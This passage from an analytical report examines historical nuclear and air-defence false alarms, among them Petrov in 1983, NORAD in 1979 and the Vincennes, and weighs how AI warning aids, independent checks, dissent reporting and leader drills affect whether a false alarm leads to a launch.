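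In the earlier crisis example, if AI made false alarms ten times rarer without missing more attacks, the chance that a lone alarm was real would rise from about 50% to about 91%, still short of the 99% threshold for a launch. A drawback is that an officer might never see the system make a mistake. A false alarm every 1,000 days comes about once in three years, so most officers would see one, but at a tenth of that rate it would come about once in 27 years.

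Chris Andrews of the National Defense University, who questioned both debaters, pointed out that humans have a poor record too. In 2007 the US Air Force lost track of six nuclear missiles for 36 hours. Scharre agreed that simple automated checks could help with errors like that, but he objected to complex systems that their operators do not understand. Mineiro said that the person who decides must be accountable. But when the moderator asked whether anyone could always trace responsibility for an AI's contribution to a bad decision, she answered, "No. You would not."

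### What each safeguard would need

Showing people the raw data helps only if they can read them in the time available and have permission to act on what they see. SAC's controller had the direct sensor display in June 1980, but he was under instructions to respond to any indication of an attack. The software the Pentagon wants must handle bursts of about five gigabytes a minute, which no one can inspect. A useful display would have to show a few simple facts, such as which sensors have detected something and which have not. Its data should arrive by a route that bypasses the AI. Staff would also need to practise reading it, because people lose skills that a machine takes over, as the workshop's participants noted.

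The Soviet computer gave the 1983 alarm its highest confidence rating, but such ratings are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that alerts rated 99% are real 99 times in 100. Suppose a system's 99% alerts are right 99% of the time in tests split equally between simulated attacks and quiet days. On a peaceful day, when the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000,000, the same alert would be right about 1 time in 10,000. In the crisis example it would be right about 9% of the time. The rating therefore means little unless the screen also shows the chance of an attack that the software assumed beforehand. Even then, nobody can check the highest ratings against real attacks.

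A separate channel without AI has to differ from the main one in its sensors, its software and the people who run it. It would then also protect against an enemy tampering with the AI's training data, which Scharre says testers might not notice. The workshop's participants thought that much of the American nuclear command system was too old to run modern AI, so the older equipment could become the second channel if the Pentagon paid to keep it.

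Commanders would also need a rule for what to do when the channels disagree. Suppose each channel raises a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000 and misses 1% of attacks, and their errors are independent. If either channel can trigger the alarm alone, false alarms roughly double. If both must agree, false alarms almost disappear, but the system misses about 2% of attacks. The first rule suits precautions such as sending crews to their aircraft, and the second suits a launch.

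To run drills with false alarms, trainers need to know what the false alarms will look like. Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce Patriot's false tracks in 2003, and a machine-learning system's failures may be harder to predict. Trainers would have to look for them by feeding the software strange lighting, broken sensors and unusual launches, then add the mistakes they found to the drills. The drills would need to run on separate computers, since test data reached the live screens in November 1979. Supervisors would have to accept crews taking too long because they are checking. Some drills should simulate real attacks, or crews will learn to reject every alarm.

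## Why some operators doubted the machine, and whether a leader would

A trainer who writes drills to teach operators to doubt alarms has to know what made people doubt real ones. The documented cases differ in what the machine reported, how long people had, and what other information they could check.

| Case and result | What the machine reported | Was it right? | Time | Second source at hand | System's reputation | If nobody acted | Who could object |
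|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, November 1979: rejected | A mass Soviet attack | No | Under six minutes to reject it | Direct sensor data | Two or three false computer reports a year | No launch, but bombers exposed in a real attack | Officers at four command posts |
| SAC, June 1980: started engines, then rejected | 2 missiles, rising to 2,020 | No | About two minutes to the engine start | Direct sensor data, and NORAD by telephone | A false mass attack seven months earlier | No launch, but bombers exposed in a real attack | The duty controller, against his instructions |
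| Serpukhov-15, 1983: rejected | About five missiles | No | 8 to 15 minutes | The satellites' picture, and radars later | New, with earlier false alarms | No launch, but the alarm went up unchallenged | Petrov and three higher command posts |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995: rejected | A missile like a Trident | In part: a real rocket, but no weapon | About ten minutes | Other tracking stations, which saw the same rocket | Poor | No launch | Radar officers and command centres |
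| Vincennes, 1988: fired | A climbing aircraft | Yes | Under four minutes | Other consoles, and USS Sides | Very high | No shot, but the ship exposed to an attacker | Officers in the room, the flagship, Sides |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003: fired | An anti-radiation missile | No | One minute, or under ten seconds | Only the track's next few seconds | High, by training | Probably no shot | Two soldiers in a cabin |
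| Patriot and the F/A-18, 2003: fired | A ballistic missile | No | Seconds | A second battery with the same kind of radar | Poor in this battalion | No shot until someone readied the launchers | Two batteries and a command post |
| Alpha and Echo Batteries, 2003: held fire | Ballistic missiles | No | Longer at Alpha | The tracks' flight data | Poor | Probably no shot | The batteries' officers |
| Flight 752, 2020: fired | A target coming from the direction of Iraq | No | 43 seconds, by Iran's timeline | A coordination centre, out of reach | Unknown | No shot | The operator |
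| Gettysburg, 2024: fired | Aircraft with no friendly mark | No | Unclear | The carrier, which gave conflicting information | Faulty, but the watch did not know | No shot | The watch, the captain, the strike group's staff |

### What the doubters had in common

Officers rejected the alarm outright in three of the four nuclear cases. In the fourth, in June 1980, crews started engines before officers rejected it. Crews fired in five of the six other cases. Five conditions recur where people doubted the warning: they could check another source themselves, they knew of earlier false alarms, they thought an attack implausible, they expected to lose little by waiting, and their position allowed them to object.

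The officers of 1979 and 1980 could look at sensor data that had bypassed the faulty display. Petrov could look at the satellites' picture, and Alpha Battery's officers could look at the track's speed. Most of those who fired had only other people's reports or no report at all. Captain Rogers heard altitudes from men at consoles, and the Iranian operator could not reach the centre whose answer he needed.

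The loss of Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, with 298 people on board, is a starker example. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of air defence crews, examines the case. An international investigation found that a Russian-made Buk missile had destroyed the airliner, though Russia denies involvement. A Buk launcher normally works with a command vehicle and a large search radar, but this one was operating alone, and its crew probably had no civil air traffic data. Ukraine had lost more than ten military aircraft over the region in four weeks, and some specialists think the crew mistook the airliner for another military aircraft.

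A poor reputation helped people to doubt, as it did the Soviet warning officers. A high one kept the captain of Sides quiet.

Political calm helped too. The four nuclear alarms came when the two sides were not fighting, and Petrov could ask why anyone would attack that night. All five crews that fired were in a battle or expecting an attack.

In almost every case, no missile would have been fired if the operator had done nothing, so the default alone cannot explain who fired. People differed in how much they expected to lose by waiting. A warning officer who took another two minutes did not risk losing a ship, as a captain in the Gulf did. Captains there had the example of USS Stark. According to Bode and Watts, its crew observed an Iraqi fighter for an hour in May 1987, and its captain decided not to engage. Two missiles from the fighter killed 37 sailors.

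Petrov and the officers at NORAD could also question a warning as part of their jobs, because their centres were there to check whether warnings were real. The two sailors on Sides who recognised the aircraft as a scheduled flight could only tell an officer, who did not remember hearing them.

Bode and Watts proposed a partly similar list. They say an operator must know how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, understand the surrounding situation, and be able to scrutinise the system's choice. They want international law to require all three. Their list does not account for the harm that waiting can do, though, and all three requirements take time. In automatic mode, many of the close-in weapons they catalogued take about six seconds from detection to firing, too little time for anyone to scrutinise the choice.

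The table cannot show which condition mattered most, because the conditions tended to occur together. Warning centres had nearly all of them and crews in combat had few. Alpha and Echo Batteries are the most useful exceptions, since their officers doubted the machine in the middle of a war, but those accounts rest on unnamed sources. The table also contains no real attack that somebody wrongly dismissed. If the Stark were added, it would include at least one person who was wrong to hold back.

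### Cases that do not fit

SAC's duty controller had a direct display, there had been a recent false alarm, and the country was at peace, yet he ordered the engines started. Conditions that favor doubt have no effect when a person's orders are to act on any indication of attack.

The Patriot battalion that fired on the F/A-18 already distrusted its equipment but had no reliable way to tell which reported missiles were false. Petrov, by contrast, knew the machine well and had a firm idea of what an American attack would look like, though his second source was weak.

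The Vincennes is the hardest case to explain, because the ship's displays showed the aircraft's correct altitude and an officer had suggested that it might be an airliner. Bode and Watts are reluctant to attribute the shootdown to human error and instead blame the complexity of how people and machines work together. This accounts for the confusing displays better than it explains why the captain fired after hearing and acknowledging the officer's warning.

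In 1995, comparing sensors would not have exposed the mistake. The Russian officers recognized it because they had time to keep watching the track, whereas NORAD had relied on a second source.

### What a leader would lack

A president would meet few of these conditions. He would get a summary instead of the data, and in Blair's timeline that briefing lasts about one minute. He could not look at the satellite picture himself, and he would know that two displays disagreed only if someone told him. A briefing that short leaves little time for anything but fast, intuitive reactions, which Slovic and Lin (2020) argue dominate human thinking and may be the worst way to decide about nuclear weapons.

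A leader would also lack the experience that made operators sceptical. Podvig notes that false or doubtful alarms reached the Soviet General Staff's command post fairly regularly, so the officers there had seen alarms turn out to be false. The American system filters alarms so thoroughly that a president may see none before having to decide whether to launch.

An alarm that reaches a leader will probably come during a crisis. Soviet officers found sudden alarms easier to dismiss because they believed a nuclear war would follow a long confrontation, but during such a confrontation the same belief makes an alarm more believable. Podvig judged in 2025 that hostility between the United States and Russia was more intense than at any time since the Cuban Missile Crisis. He thought the war in Ukraine had introduced almost every factor that makes accidents more likely, although he saw some evidence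 that it had also made all sides more cautious.

Finally, his advisers may tell him that he will lose the silo missiles if he waits. Global Zero calls this "use or lose" pressure, and the military has long felt it. A Strategic Air Command history from 1968, which the National Security Archive has published in part, suggested that firing on warning was "the best military answer" to submarine missiles aimed at the silos.

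The deadline is less strict than it sounds. A 1975 RAND report in the same collection estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. In Blair's timeline, where the first warheads land at minute 27, that would move the deadline from minute 17 to about minute 20. It would still apply only to saving the silo missiles, though a president told "you must decide now" may not realise that.

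A president has the standing to object because nobody can overrule his refusal to launch, whereas a Patriot operator or a petty officer could worry about how his superiors would react.

### What a leader would bring

Leaders also know things that operators do not. A president may know that talks are going well, or that the other side's leaders are travelling and have no visible reason to start a war. *Politically unthinkable* argues that strategists' scenarios include nuclear use, unlike real crises since 1945, because they leave out political factors that anyone can observe in such crises. A president would have those factors in mind when the warning arrived, but the software would not take them into account.

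Wargames offer some evidence that officials are reluctant to launch nuclear weapons. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) uses the declassified records of 26 American political-military games from 1958 to 1972, in which senior officials generally chose not to launch. According to *Article Review 120* (Ludvik, 2019), they discussed deterrence in twelve games, the practical uselessness of nuclear weapons in nine, reputation in eight and ethics in only three. The officials were much more cautious than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s.

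The games are a poor guide to how a leader would respond to an attack warning, however. Ludvik's examples concern limited wars in which the players considered whether to use nuclear weapons first. Their most common reason for restraint was fear of retaliation. A president who believes that hundreds of missiles are already on their way may think the retaliation has begun, and that fear then loses most of its force unless he doubts the warning. Ludvik also found roughly a quarter of Pauly's coding decisions debatable and the scenario descriptions thin.

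In the Nuclear Biscuit simulation, by contrast, two-thirds of participants launched. They had a few minutes and nobody to consult, whereas Pauly's officials debated. Seniority may explain part of the difference, but so may the time available and the chance to consult others, and a real president would have little of either.

Political judgment can also make a false alarm more convincing. Yuri Andropov had told his officers to watch for a surprise attack, and he would have brought that expectation to any conference call in 1983. Personal attitudes matter too. Scientific American reports surveys by Paul Slovic and colleagues in which people who favoured the death penalty and other punitive domestic policies were more willing to approve a nuclear strike on Iran to save American troops. The scenario did not involve incoming missiles, but a president's temperament would presumably also affect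 his response to a warning.

No leader has ever launched on a warning, but that is very weak evidence that none would. Yeltsin is the only leader reported to have joined an emergency conference over a warning, and he probably did not. At most one case of restraint is compatible with almost any rate of launching. Unal and colleagues, summarizing an earlier Chatham House study, write that human judgment frequently averted nuclear incidents, but in the cases described here that judgment came mostly from officers well below the top. *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War* calls for stronger safeguards because biases and emotions can distort a leader's decision.

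A leader can therefore doubt a warning on political grounds, but for technical grounds he depends almost entirely on the people below him. They can protect him by stopping a false alarm before it reaches him or, if it does reach him, by telling him why they doubt it.

### How much belief a surviving alarm deserves

An alarm that has passed several honest checks deserves more belief than one fresh from the sensor. Bayes' rule gives the size of the gain. Take the odds that an alarm is real, meaning the chance that it is real divided by the chance that it is false. Let s be the share of real attacks that a check passes upward, and f the share of false alarms that it passes. Each check multiplies the odds by s/f, so after three checks

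odds after = odds before × (s₁/f₁) × (s₂/f₂) × (s₃/f₃)

as long as each check makes its mistakes independently of the others.

Suppose, using invented figures, that each check passes 95% of real attacks and 10% of false alarms. In the crisis example, a lone alarm had about a 50% chance of being real. Passing one check raises that to about 90%, two to about 99% and three to about 99.9%, so a leader could reasonably believe such an alarm. In peacetime, when a lone alarm had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real, passing the same three checks raises the chance only to about 46%.

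Strict checks reject some warnings of real attacks. If each check rejects 5% of them, three independent checks together reject about 14%, and the leader hears of those attacks too late or not at all.

If each level trusts the level below and passes everything up, s and f are both 1, the odds never change, and the chance stays at 50% however many officers approve the alarm. If each level instead makes a weak check that passes 99% of real attacks and 80% of false alarms, three levels raise the chance only from 50% to about 65%. The flagship's approval of the shot from Vincennes was a weak check of this kind, since the admiral relied partly on his confidence in Rogers and in Aegis.

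People at every level can also check a warning honestly and still miss the same false alarms. If the same one in ten fools every level, three checks catch about 90% of false alarms, whereas three independent checks with the same error rate would catch 99.9%.

The American records for January 1979 to June 1980 suggest that the lower checks worked, since only four alarms reached a threat assessment conference and none reached the president. But four alarms are a weak test of the check between that conference and the president. Even if that check let through half of all false alarms, it would still stop four in a row about one time in sixteen.

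The four false alarms that routine conferences did not settle had unusual causes, such as a falling rocket body and a faulty chip. If a false alarm ever reaches a president, several people will also have failed to explain it, and it will probably look convincing. Better filtering makes any alarm that gets through more likely to be real, but it also gives leaders less practice at doubting alarms.

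The timetable may also weaken the filter when it matters. In the Global Zero (2020) timeline, warning teams report only an initial level of confidence after four minutes, so the president could be on the line before they had finished checking.

A leader cannot tell whether three levels have tested an alarm or passed it on without testing it, because either way it reaches him as "high confidence". He could find out by asking what each level looked at that the level below had not, and what they would expect to see if the warning were false. Even a good answer would settle only whether to believe the alarm. A launch would still need to meet the threshold of 99% or more.

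### Getting an operator's doubt to the leader

**Reporting dissent.** A single confidence level doesn't show whether officers disagree. Beside its confidence, the warning centre could report whether any qualified officer dissents and which sensors should have detected the attack but have not. Suppose an alarm reaches the president with a 90% chance of being real, and that somebody dissents in 5% of real attacks and 60% of false alarms. A dissent lowers the chance to about 43%, and the absence of dissent raises it to about 96%.

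The scheme depends on officers dissenting only when they have a reason to doubt the warning. If they learn to dissent to protect themselves, and do so in half of all real attacks, a dissent lowers the chance that the attack is real only from 90% to about 88% and wastes part of the president's few minutes. An enemy who knew that one objection could stall a response might also try to provoke one, for example by jamming a radar. A partial remedy is to give the dissenter no veto and limit the dissent to one sentence that names the missing evidence.

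Wider consultation faces the same problem with time. A specialist quoted by NTI proposes requiring a president to consult the cabinet, the military and the National Security Council before using nuclear weapons, but only when the decision is not urgent. That would restrain a president who wanted to strike first but do little for one responding to a warning.

**Allowing the answer "unknown".** An American warning officer who thinks the odds are even must choose between "no", which ends the matter, and "medium", which means waking the president. In 1983 Petrov firmly reported a false alarm without saying how unsure he was. An officer allowed to answer "unknown" could pass on his uncertainty without reporting medium confidence in an attack.

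Officers might overuse "unknown", since it carries less blame than a wrong "no". A frightened president might also hear it as "possible", and an enemy could try to create the uncertainty that produces it. An officer who answers "unknown" should add what would settle the question and when, such as "the radars will report at minute 15". The answer could be enough to justify minor precautions but not a launch. A rule against firing on an "unknown" is harder to accept on a warship, because the captain of the Stark gave an uncertain contact the benefit of the doubt and his ship was hit.

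If every exercise simulates a real attack, a president who always launches never makes a mistake. In some exercises, the right decision should be not to launch, because the warning contains a flaw that he could find by asking, such as a sensor that has detected nothing. The staff should judge him on whether he asked. The officers who brief him would also practise raising the flaw instead of leaving it in a subordinate's notes.

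For exercises to help, leaders would first have to take part in them. Anderson (2022), in *The Value of Nuclear Crisis Simulations*, argues that senior civilians should join simulations of crisis decisions, and that the Pentagon's wargames are often narrow in scope. In a letter to The Washington Times, a reader claims that Jimmy Carter, in 1977, was the last president to practise a launch under attack, though a retired general thought it was Reagan. The reader wants every president-elect to go through a full exercise, but an exercise that rehearses only launching could make a wrong launch easier.

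Critics could object that an enemy who learns that presidents practise refusing to launch may expect no answer to a real attack. Continuing the drill past the decision can meet part of this objection. A president might refuse to launch at minute 17, receive reports of explosions at minute 30, and then order a response from the submarines. He would be practising how to decline to fire on a warning without declining to retaliate. Knowing that it is a drill should also not let him guess whether the warning will prove false.

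All three measures work better if people have time to doubt the warning. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) published a proposal, called "decide under attack", to let the president order a delayed response. It is meant to guard against both failing to answer a real attack and answering a false warning. Blair wanted to go further and remove both launch on warning and first use from the president's options.

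People who worry about deterrence resist these proposals most strongly. Ford's *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (2010) presents both their case and the critics'. Congress required the Institute for Defense Analyses to study the question, and the institute aimed to describe the benefits of the existing capability alongside the fear of a launch on a false warning. An enemy who is sure that the silo missiles will be held back may be more tempted to strike them. Blair himself accepted, in the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, that the present protocol on paper allows time to assess an attack, brief the president and launch the missiles before they are hit. A delayed response gives up some of that capability. It also requires the order to get through after the first explosions, and Blair doubted that it would.
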